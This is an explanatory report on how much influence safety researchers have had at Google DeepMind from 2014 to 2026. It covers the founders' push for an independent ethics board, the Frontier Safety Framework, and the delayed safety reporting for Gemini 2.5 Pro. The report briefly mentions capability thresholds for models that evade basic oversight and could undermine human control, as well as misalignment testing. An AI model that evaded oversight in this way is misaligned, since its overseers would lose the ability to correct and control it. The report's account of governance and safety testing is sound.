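# Safety researchers' influence at Google DeepMind, 2014 to 2026

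## The ethics board and the bid for independence, 2014 to 2021

Google DeepMind is the laboratory that builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 as DeepMind. Their stated aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as a person. Google bought the company in 2014 for more than $500 million and reorganised itself under a holding company, Alphabet, the next year. Hassabis ran the lab until August 2026, when he gave up the title of chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

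Some of the lab's researchers work on making advanced AI do what people intend. For most of the lab's time under Google, people inside and outside it have disagreed about whether these safety researchers influence what the company trains, releases and sells. They have influence when a decision comes out differently because of them, and the degree varies. They advise when they give an opinion that executives can ignore, which counts as influence only if it changes someone's mind. They shape a decision when they change its terms, for example by adding a test before a launch or delaying the launch. They stop a decision when they, or a body that takes up their concern, can block something executives want to do.

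DeepMind's founders began by believing that safety concerns could influence decisions only inside a structure that Google could not overrule, and they spent about seven years trying to get one. Others in this dispute think influence comes from being trusted and from being present when people make decisions.

### Why the founders wanted a board Google could not overrule

The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) relays Parmy Olson's Wall Street Journal report that DeepMind's founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Olson attributed this to people familiar with the founders' plans. A company that owned AGI would have an enormous commercial reason to use it. If it also appointed and paid the overseers and could disband them, their objections would hold only as long as the company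 chose to respect them. To have real power to stop Google, overseers would therefore need authority based on something outside its control, such as a contract, a block of board seats or a separate legal entity.

Suleyman pressed Google hardest for an ethics and safety board, according to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of the lab.

The argument has two weak points, and both caused trouble later. First, AGI research is expensive, and whoever funds it can threaten to stop, regardless of any contract. Second, a board that Google cannot overrule is not necessarily a good one. If the founders controlled it, power over AGI would pass from a large company to three men, and outsiders would have no more say than before.

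### The board nobody would name

The public learned of the ethics board from a leak in January 2014, when news of the sale broke. Google had promised to set up the board to oversee its use of DeepMind's technology, and had also promised the founders that the technology would not be used for military purposes. In an early interview quoted by 9to5Google, Hassabis said he was setting up the board "inside Google" to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI. He laughed about how distant those downsides were, since the lab was still teaching its software to play Atari games.

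In 2016 he gave a few more details about the board in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence*, a profile in MIT Technology Review. He said its members included lawyers and businesspeople, and that their names would probably come out "shortly". He was also working to convene a similar external board that several computing companies would share. He said DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when they planned experiments: "We're nowhere near anything we would be worried about." The aim for the time being was to get everyone up to speed. The board was therefore not yet even advising, because nobody was bringing it decisions.

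DeepMind did not release the names of its ethics board's members. In October 2017 it launched a research group, DeepMind Ethics & Society, with six independent fellows and eight full-time researchers, and promised to publish all of the group's work. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* pointed out that nothing suggested the new group would examine DeepMind's own conduct, and that the older board remained secret. Suleyman told Wired UK at the time that the older board dealt with the ethics of AGI, a problem he said was ten to thirty years away.

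The strongest claim about the board's powers came in 2019 from the journalist Hal Hodson, writing in The Economist's magazine *1843*. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* quotes the central passage. According to Hodson, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition, and it prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind made, "whenever it may be created". Hodson's source, a person familiar with the transaction, said this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep its most valuable and dangerous technology. If that is right, then from the start the founders had won a power to stop, at least on paper.

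The same board looks weak in Mallaby's history. It first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale. By Mallaby's account, the meeting produced nothing. Within months Musk was backing OpenAI, a new rival lab set up as a non-profit. Next Big Idea Club's *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, a summary of Olson's book *Supremacy*, says Musk told OpenAI's engineers that Hassabis was an evil genius bent on dominating the world. Independent seats are hard to fill because an outsider with the knowledge and standing to oversee an AGI project may well want to run one himself.

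These accounts do not fit together well. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society*, drawing on the Guardian, reports that the board convened in early 2016, several months after the SpaceX meeting. Perhaps the first gathering failed and the company started again with different people, which would fit Hassabis's remark that spring about names to come. Or somebody may have confused the board with a panel of nine experts that DeepMind set up in February 2016 to review its work for Britain's National Health Service. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

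The board's membership is also unclear. Hassabis mentioned lawyers and businesspeople. 9to5Google, reporting on Hodson's article, repeated a rumour that all three founders sat on the board, while Futurism took the same article to mean that Hassabis and his original team controlled the board. It could have included both lawyers and founders. But a board with a founder majority would protect DeepMind from Google without providing much oversight of DeepMind itself.

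The conflict over the board's power matters most. If the founders already held a contract that put AGI beyond Google's reach, it is unclear why they spent the following years bargaining for a new structure. One possible explanation is that the contract covered only AGI. Until AGI existed and somebody with authority declared that it did, Google could still set budgets, move teams and decide on products. The board would then have had a veto over one event at an unknown date and no say in anything before it. That fits both Suleyman's estimate of ten to thirty years and Hassabis's account of engineers who needed no advice. Another possible explanation is that the agreement was weaker than Hodson's source believed. The long negotiation that followed somewhat supports this second explanation, though it is compatible with either.

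### Project Mario

The founders' campaign for a new structure was called Project Mario. Mallaby gives the fullest account, in the book and in an excerpt that the magazine Colossus published in March 2026. The founders, not safety researchers, did the bargaining, which limits what the episode can show about the safety team. A signed deal would have changed whom a worried researcher could appeal to, but the talks are little evidence of whether managers were listening to researchers in the meantime.

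The plan centred on what the founders called a 3-3-3 board, with three seats for DeepMind, three for Alphabet and three for independent members. If such a board decided by simple majority, five of the nine votes would carry a motion. Alphabet's three directors and DeepMind's three would each need two independents to pass a motion the other side opposed, and neither side could block a motion alone. The independents would decide the outcome when the companies disagreed, but could be outvoted when they agreed. If some decisions needed seven votes, any three members voting together could block them, so Alphabet would have a veto. Who could block a decision therefore depended on the voting rule and on who could appoint and remove the independents, as well as on the number of seats.

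The 3-3-3 design was a concession compared with the founder-controlled board in Futurism's reading of Hodson. The founders would have had a third of the seats, and outsiders could have voted against them. This partly addressed the complaint that the founders only wanted to replace Google's control with their own.

In 2016 the plan reached a term sheet, an outline of a deal's main points from which parties can usually still withdraw, but it did not lead to a settlement. Pichai, by then chief executive of Google, objected. He had a clear reason to, since the proposal would have loosened Google's hold on its best-known AI lab and, as The Verge noted, Google's executives had said repeatedly that the company's future lay in AI. The founders had no comparable power, because if they declined an offer from Google, they would still be inside a company that Google owned.

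The founders then tried to improve their position by preparing to leave. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion towards their $5 billion plan, which made the threat to leave credible, at least for a while. DeepMind lost £477 million, or about $660 million, in 2019, according to The Verge. At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would have covered about a year and a half of losses and the full $5 billion between seven and eight years, but the losses were rising.

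It also added people who could refuse, since Hoffman or any other backer could decline to pay when the time came. Google could decline to sell. The founders could then resign and take willing colleagues with them, but Google would keep the company and its computers. Whether Google would also have kept the research depends on the agreement that Hodson described. If Google really could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally, the founders' threat to leave was much stronger.

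In 2017 DeepMind's leaders gathered the staff at Aviemore, a resort town in the Scottish Highlands, and announced that the lab would break away from Google, although no final contract existed. The announcement made failure worse for the founders, because they would be breaking a promise to their own employees. It may also have put some pressure on Google, since a refusal would disappoint hundreds of researchers whom other companies were eager to hire.

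Google answered with a red-lined draft, which marked its deletions and changes to the proposed terms. This was an easy way for an owner to refuse, because each struck clause sent the founders back to negotiate while the existing arrangement stayed in force. Google had no deadline to meet. The founders could have set one by leaving, but they did not.

A second term sheet followed in 2018, with funding of $15 billion over ten years. That is an average of $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss, so on paper it answered the objection that an independent DeepMind could not cover its costs. The sum also suggests that Alphabet took the idea more seriously than its eventual refusal implies. According to Next Big Idea Club's summary of Olson's book, Google at one point agreed to let DeepMind spin out into something like a non-governmental organisation. But neither an agreement in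 principle nor a term sheet is a signed contract, so Alphabet could still refuse.

Even a signed agreement would have left the lab dependent on Alphabet's money. If independent directors had voted to hold back a profitable system, Alphabet might have reconsidered its funding. A binding ten-year schedule of payments would have protected the lab for that decade. After that, the lab would have needed another source of income to stay free to refuse, quite possibly from selling the technology that the board was supposed to restrain.

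### What Google did with its other review bodies

While these talks went on, Google used its power to close two bodies that oversaw AI work. DeepMind had started a health division in 2016 to bring AI into hospitals, and two years later Google absorbed it into a new unit, Google Health. According to Futurism's summary of Hodson's reporting, Google gave DeepMind and the hospitals little notice. The panel reviewing the division's health-service work had questioned its own access to information, the force of its recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* covered the panel's closure in April 2019. That month Google also dissolved a separate advisory council on AI after criticism of some of the members it had picked. It wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible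 development of AI* (2019) that it was "going back to the drawing board".

Both bodies were purely advisory, and Google ended both. This is fairly good evidence for the founders' argument. The health panel had raised the same worry about independence that the founders were raising in private, but its members had no way to act on it. It is weaker evidence about whether a board with legal powers would have done better, because Google never signed an agreement creating one after the acquisition.

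### How the talks ended

In May 2021 Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google had ended the negotiations. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that Hassabis had told employees in an April video call. Its summary lists a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use among the options that DeepMind's leaders had put forward. Google had bought the lab and was still covering its losses, and the reason it gave DeepMind was that a non-profit structure made no sense given how much it had spent.

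Google declined to create a separate structure because it had a large investment in AGI, which is a strong reason from a shareholder's point of view. This was more or less what the founders had feared, since they wanted the structure because an owner with such an investment would put it first. The talks could fail on that point without either side acting in bad faith, and no arrangement of board seats would have resolved it. Only a funder willing to pay without owning the result could have done so, and the founders had found just one, with a fifth of the sum they needed.

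A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years and still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". Operational autonomy lets researchers choose their projects and colleagues, but it gives them no power over what the parent company does with the results.

Olson reported that the Advanced Technology Review Council, an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's work. The council was reportedly Google's highest review board. Google had already been running a layered review system of this sort, which it described six months after publishing its AI Principles in June 2018. The system consisted of a responsible innovation team that made initial assessments, a group of senior experts from across Alphabet, and a council of senior executives above them. Singh reported that Google also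 planned to enlarge its team studying the ethics of AI.

Executives at that level can stop a project, and a safety researcher with a good case might persuade them to. The founders had wanted somebody other than Google to hold that power. Under the new arrangement, the people reviewing DeepMind's most consequential work worked for the company that stood to profit from it. Olson did not report what had happened to the board that Google promised in 2014, and Google had still not named its members.

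## The case for influence from inside

After Google refused to let DeepMind become independent, Hassabis lost faith in boards. According to Mallaby, he concluded that a board would probably make the wrong decision "when it came to the crunch". Hassabis came to think that safety depends on trust between him and the people who run Google, because that trust lets him take part in their decisions.

### Hassabis's argument and Turner's reply

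Outside directors meet a few times a year and depend on the company for their information. They may first hear of a project after the company has spent the money and chosen a launch date, when they can do little except approve or refuse. Someone who works on the model can object months earlier, when the plan is easier to change, and can suggest a fix along with the objection. Executives are also more likely to believe a warning from a colleague who has been right before.

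The poor record of Google's own oversight bodies gives Hassabis some support too.

A researcher who objects to every launch, though, soon loses the trust that made executives listen, so she has to choose her objections. That is often sensible, but she may also keep saving her influence for a more important decision and never use it.

Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from the lab in 2026 over Google's Pentagon contract, thinks Hassabis has this backwards. Turner argued that an insider faces the same hard decisions as a board, but with no transparency and worse incentives. An executive owns shares in the company, has friends there and may see himself as part of it, all of which make it harder to refuse. Turner would rather build arrangements that need less trust. He also pointed out that Hassabis first tried to get a semi-independent board, and settled on trust only after Pichai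 turned him down.

That order of events does not make Hassabis wrong, since people learn from plans that fail. But this plan failed in negotiation, and no independent board ever faced a crisis. Hassabis learned from the talks how hard it is to get such a board from Google, but very little about how its members would behave.

Turner's point about transparency is true of only some boards. Google never named the members of its 2014 ethics board, which made the board about as opaque as a private conversation between executives. A board is more transparent than a trusted executive only if outsiders can learn what it decided, or at least that the company overruled it.

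His point about incentives is harder to answer. If people give way under pressure, as Hassabis believes, then somebody whose wealth and career depend on the company will probably give way too. But an insider learns of plans earlier than an outsider and has more chances to change them, so the case for influence from inside depends heavily on access to the people building the models.

### How safety staff can affect a model

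That access improved in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI research group, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Google said the new unit would help it build "more capable systems more safely and responsibly". Fortune (2023) reported that Pichai also expected the merger to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". A year later he moved the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into the lab. DeepMind's safety researchers now belonged to the organisation that trained Google's main commercial models.

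Safety researchers inside the lab can affect a model while their colleagues are still training it. In an April 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) described research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on keeping a model's long-term planning understandable to people. If Gemini's developers adopt such work, the model changes without anyone having to overrule an executive. The lab wrote that one of its methods was the first to demonstrate a particular safety benefit in language models, but a published result doesn't show that anyone used the method in Gemini.

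Staff also test models for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. It also describes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. A test result is harder for an executive to dismiss than a colleague's opinion, especially if company policy attaches consequences to it, as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does.

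### Who decides when a model reaches a threshold

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. The current one, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), is dated 17 April. It centres on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Version 3.1 introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. One of them covers models that understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they could undermine human control.

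Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, staff assess how close it comes to these levels. If it reaches none, Google treats the risks the framework covers as acceptable and can continue to develop the model and release it. If it reaches a level, staff add safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. For a critical level, they also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google has committed to releasing such a model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

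On paper, this gives the testers a way to shape a launch. If they find that a model has reached a level and managers accept the finding, colleagues have to do more work and put the release through a further review. The power to stop the release lies with a governance function that Google does not identify. In the framework's single paragraph on governance, Google writes that it has allocated responsibilities across the organisation and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures".

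A member of GovAI, which researches AI governance, reviewed the text in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed the tracked levels and the tighter security standard but found the governance section thin. Google does not explain there who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, which a safety researcher who thinks a launch is a mistake would need to know.

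Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025), published in February, named three councils as examples of bodies that would approve the response when a model came near a critical level: the lab's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The response could include putting release or further development "on hold" until staff had adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), issued that September, omitted the councils' names and the explicit option to pause.

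This may have changed little in practice. Google had mentioned the councils as examples and the pause as a possibility, so nobody was required to stop anything, and executives can presumably still order a pause. But a worried researcher could once cite company policy that mentioned halting development. The newer text is stricter in other ways. The release check in version 2.0 applied only when Google made a model generally available, while the check in version 3.1 also covers more limited outside releases and some high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research.

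The check still leaves Google considerable discretion. Google can keep developing a model that has reached a critical level without first showing that its release safeguards work, as long as it judges the model secure enough against theft and tampering. Reviewers may also consider what rival models can do. If another company already offers a similarly capable model with weak safeguards, they can reason that releasing Google's would add little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

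Google (2026) gave some of the missing detail about who decides in its 2026 report on responsible AI, writing that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". The forum can presumably also refuse a release, so someone inside the lab does seem to have the power to stop one. Google also described an AGI Futures Council made up of its senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. The council is similar in seniority to the executive review body that Google offered DeepMind in 2021, but it also includes Alphabet directors, who can overrule management.

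Google describes a weaker role for the councils with safety in their names. Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which the lab described in April 2025 as "making recommendations on safety measures", an advisory role. The Responsibility and Safety Council monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments, according to a December announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its reviews could carry more weight than advice if a bad one can block a launch, but the framework does not specify whether it can, and its governance section does not mention the Launch Review forum. Google has therefore described a forum that can apparently stop a release, but has not shown that an objection from the AGI Safety Council would bind that forum.

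### What the researchers have said

The best evidence that safety staff have influence would be a decision they can name. Legg spoke publicly about AGI safety in April 2025, when the lab published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper by Rohin Shah, Anca Dragan, Neel Nanda, Legg and many colleagues. According to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), the lab meant the paper to start a conversation, not to give instructions. Legg told Axios that AGI would be "a very powerful technology, and it can and should be regulated". His call for government regulation suggests that one of the most senior safety advocates inside Google does not think internal influence is enough by itself.

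Dragan, who headed the lab's work on AI safety and alignment, announced version 3.0 of the framework that September with her colleagues Four Flynn and Helen King. The announcement, which Google DeepMind (2025) updated the following April for version 3.1, describes a procedure that includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Dragan helped present the rules and probably helped write them, but the announcement doesn't show that they ever delayed a launch.

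The April paper's influence is clearer. In versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the framework, the lab refers readers to the paper for the safeguards it may use against misuse and misalignment. The safety team's research had therefore reached the people who drafted company policy within about five months. This is some evidence of influence, though on a policy document that lists the safeguards as measures staff may choose from.

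Neither Legg's remarks nor Dragan's announcement names a training run, release or contract that came out differently because of safety staff. This omission is only weak evidence that no such case exists. A researcher who talks a colleague out of a bad idea leaves no public record, and confidentiality agreements may keep staff from describing larger disputes. Google also has little reason to advertise that it nearly released something unsafe. But if the best examples are private, outsiders have to take insiders' word for them, and the founders had wanted a board so that safety would not depend on that kind of trust.

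### Closer to the models, then further away

Safety researchers' access is easier to observe than their success at persuasion, because Google announces its reorganisations. In *Building for our AI future* (April 2024), Pichai told employees that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined Google's central Trust and Safety group. Pichai expected the changes to clarify accountability and strengthen the "feedback loop" between models, products and users.

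This was the chief executive's own statement of the inside argument, that people who work near the developers have more effect on what the developers make. In the same memo, Pichai also warned that Google, despite its culture of open discussion, was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". A safety objection need not be disruptive or political, but an employee deciding whether to press one might still wonder whether a manager would see it that way.

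In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move the responsibility team, about 90 people, from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the unit that handles lobbying and public policy. The move was part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so its work fed into the process that can lead to a review under the framework. It also studied the psychological effects of chatbots on users.

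Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* repeats the staff objections in the Journal's report, which drew on an internal email and message-board discussions. Team members feared they would lose independence and become less able to detect threats. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the lab, and Google turned them down. *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) adds that staff had told managers about their concerns over independence and access. Both accounts rest on the Journal's reporting, so they do not corroborate each other.

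Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It said that many teams across the company work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

The reply has some merit. Teams that share methods and results may do better work, and testers can benefit from distance, since a developer rushing to launch has less power over someone who reports to a different boss. Google's framework also commits it to assessing new frontier models before release, whichever unit the testers belong to. But distance from developers helps only if the new boss has less interest in the results, and a unit that lobbies governments on AI has an obvious interest in results that look good. The access that staff worry about also supports work that a required test does not replace. Testers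 who know early what developers are building can design the right test in time, while those who receive a finished model may only be able to run last year's test.

Pichai's reasoning from 2024 counts against the new arrangement. If sitting near the developers strengthened the feedback loop then, leaving the lab should weaken it, unless Google has found another way to maintain it. The staff could not change even this decision, although they worked inside the company, had relevant expertise and told managers what they feared. Google went ahead with the plan and refused the transfers. The people who moved were not on Shah and Dragan's safety team, so the episode is limited evidence about that team's position.

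### Hassabis gives up the chief executive's post

Hassabis himself handed over to Kavukcuoglu three weeks before the Journal's report. Pichai and Hassabis told staff on 5 August, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, the lab's frontier research and the Gemini app. Hassabis would remain in contact with the lab's leaders, "advising across models and research", as Pichai put it.

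Hassabis went from running the work on Gemini to advising the person who runs it. Fortune (2026) reported that staff in London asked whether he would keep real influence over the lab's direction and whether Google was completing a shift of power to its headquarters in Mountain View, California.

As chief scientist of Alphabet, Hassabis may have more say over the company's general course than he did as the head of one unit. He wrote that he would work closely with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". He also wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while". If so, he had given up much of the daily control before he gave up the title, and the change in August was smaller than it seemed.

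The leadership change also came when Google was under pressure to move faster. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Several leading researchers had left for rivals, and Pichai told staff that the company had to "accelerate all this work". This pressure makes it harder for the lab's leader to accept a delay for safety reasons, and Hassabis no longer has the authority to accept one for Gemini.

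Hassabis's argument always rested partly on his own position. Pichai trusted him after years of working together, and he ran the lab that built the models, so he could act on a safety concern as well as raise it. Each successor has to earn that trust again, whereas an independent director's powers pass to whoever next holds the seat. Kavukcuoglu has worked with Hassabis for more than 13 years and may well listen to him as closely as before, but he reports to Pichai, and Google announced no rule requiring him to take Hassabis's advice.

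## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the letter from UK parliamentarians

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Hassabis still ran the lab, and the safety and responsibility teams worked inside it. Conditions for internal influence were about as good as they have been at Google. The company had also publicly promised to test its models and disclose certain information about them, so outsiders could compare its actions with its promises.

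It made the most detailed of these promises on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Google DeepMind's general counsel Tom Lue welcomed the commitments as a way to establish "important best practices". The commitments were voluntary, and no regulator could enforce them.

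### From the release to the letter

- 25 March 2025: Google released the model under the name Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. It published no model card, the document in which a developer reports how it built and tested a model. Within days, TIME reported, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.
- 2 April: A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that staff had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Fortune had also asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated it. The spokesperson did not answer that, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, which appeared a week later.
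- 16 April: Google published a first card, 22 days after the release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had scores for ordinary content safety, but no results from tests for dangerous capabilities and no mention of outside testers.
- 28 April: Google added those results in a 17-page update, 34 days after the release. It mentioned external testers without naming them.
- Late June: Google published a longer technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models.
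- 29 August: The campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Hassabis from members of the UK's legislatures.

Sixty parliamentarians had signed the letter when it came out, and the campaign's page later showed 63. They sat in the Commons, the Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and included the former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask for signatures.

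PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) calls the release "a troubling breach of trust." It demands that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for the safety reports on all its future models, and name the government agencies and independent groups that test each release, with the exact dates of their work. The dates matter most for judging safety staff's influence, because a test can change a launch only if it happens beforehand.

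The signatories were a little unfair to Google. They wrote that only a minimal card had appeared after a month, but it had appeared after 22 days, and they did not mention the much fuller update of 28 April. They were right, however, that Google had still not publicly named the outside testers.

When the letter came out, a Google spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

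### Google's conduct beside its promises

The wording below comes from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the official text.

| Promise | Google's conduct with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Assess risks, "including before deploying that model or system" (paragraph I) | Reported internal tests before release, but gave no dates for its dangerous-capability tests |
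| "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate" (paragraph I) | Gave the UK institute access only after release |
| "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" (preamble) | Published a short card after 22 days and dangerous-capability results after 34 |
| "Provide public transparency on the implementation" of these promises, with exceptions for added risk and commercial secrets (paragraph VII) | Described its kinds of test in the first card and its methods in the update |
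| "Explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing risks (paragraph VIII) | Left Fortune's question unanswered in April and named testers to TIME in August |

Most people would take a promise to report a model's capabilities to mean a report by the time the public can use the model. Because the promise has no deadline, Google can argue that it kept its word by publishing the card three weeks late. That reading is narrow, since a company that wanted a grace period could have written one in.

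Paragraph I leaves Google more discretion. Companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. The UK institute therefore had no clear right to early access, even though Google DeepMind is based in London.

Google's position is weakest on paragraph VIII. The words "if at all" allowed it to answer that no outsiders had taken part, but it had to explain either way. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* reaches roughly the same conclusion, arguing that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I and explicitly violated paragraph VIII. Google might reply that paragraph VIII asks for a general account of its practice, not one for each model. Even so, the company took almost five months to answer a reporter's direct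 question.

### Google's defence

Google has consistently rejected the charge. In April a spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". In August Google told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". The statement about the institute was true, but it did not make clear that the institute's check came after the launch.

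Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had already run safety tests and had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". She said Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, then publishes the card with the production launch.

This policy would be reasonable for a trial with a few thousand developers, but not for a model that Google had just given to all its free users. Google posted on X that it wanted to get the model into "more people's hands asap". The experimental label also mattered inside the company, because under the Frontier Safety Framework of the time Google could release an experimental model to the public without the release check.

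Google's defenders can also point out that other companies disclosed less. By the time of the letter, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had declined to write one for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and had published its report on the Deep Research tool 22 days late, the same delay as Google's first card. Meta's card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had concerns about other companies too and had picked Google because it was nearby.

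Whether Google kept its own promises doesn't depend on what its rivals did, though the comparison makes it look unfair to single Google out. The comparison may also help explain the lapse, since a company loses little by publishing late when its rivals do the same.

A better argument against the signatories' position is that a launch-day deadline could make safety work worse. Staff might rush their tests to meet it, or drop a more useful project to finish a document. A powerful model can also cause harm inside the company before any launch, so it may be wrong to tie disclosure to the public release. A fixed deadline of a month, announced in advance, would address much of this objection, but it would not help with tests that need to happen before the release.

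### Which tests came first

Publication dates are weak evidence of when staff ran the tests. Google could have finished them all in March and spent a month writing them up, or it could have launched the model and tested it afterwards. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought when the first card came out that the missing results suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing". He allowed that it might have finished and be holding the results back until a full release.

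In its April statement to Fortune, Google said it ran two kinds of test before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Development evaluations track a model during and after training, and assurance evaluations, run by people outside the model's development team, inform the decision to release it. The statement did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework's tests for dangerous capabilities.

In the first card, Google did include the framework tests in a list of evaluations, and wrote that it had run "a range of evaluations" before release. By 9 May it had removed the reference to release from that sentence and moved the framework tests to their own section. The edit may mean nothing, since the card now covered two versions of the model. In a more telling passage of the updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google explains that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence"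 that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical capability level.

The reasoning depends on alert thresholds, which Google sets well below the critical levels. If a model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the corresponding critical level. On that assumption, Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had finished testing the model. Google has not confirmed that it did so, though the passage would be odd to include if the new model's own results had been ready in time.

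Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, as had been assumed, but it did pass the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. On a new benchmark of cyber skills, it solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google thought a revision within months might reach the critical level. If staff learned this only after 25 March, the public already had the model by the time staff knew that most of the safety margin was gone.

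Google responded to the finding by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, and it repeated some of the cyber tests on the version it released on 6 May. The testers had a modest influence, since their finding changed their colleagues' work on later models but didn't change the March release.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes how independent groups tested the 6 May version for several weeks and could turn down its safety filters. They did not test the final version. Their findings, like the UK institute's, came too late to affect the decision to release the model in March.

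The delay may have left at least one gap in the testing. To judge whether a model could help with weapons, experts ask it open-ended questions and assess the answers. Google's staff did this for biological, radiological and nuclear risks but left chemical risks to the outside testers. If the programme in the technical report was the only outside testing, nobody had done this assessment for chemical weapons when Google released the model.

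None of this settles whether safety staff could have delayed the launch. In both cards, Google wrote that the lab's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assurance results and "made release decisions". On that account, the council could have stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger role than Google has described since. But Google did not say who sat on the council or whether it had ever refused a release. Google also mentioned only the assurance results as data for the council's decision, so members may have approved the launch without seeing the new model's results on the dangerous-capability tests.

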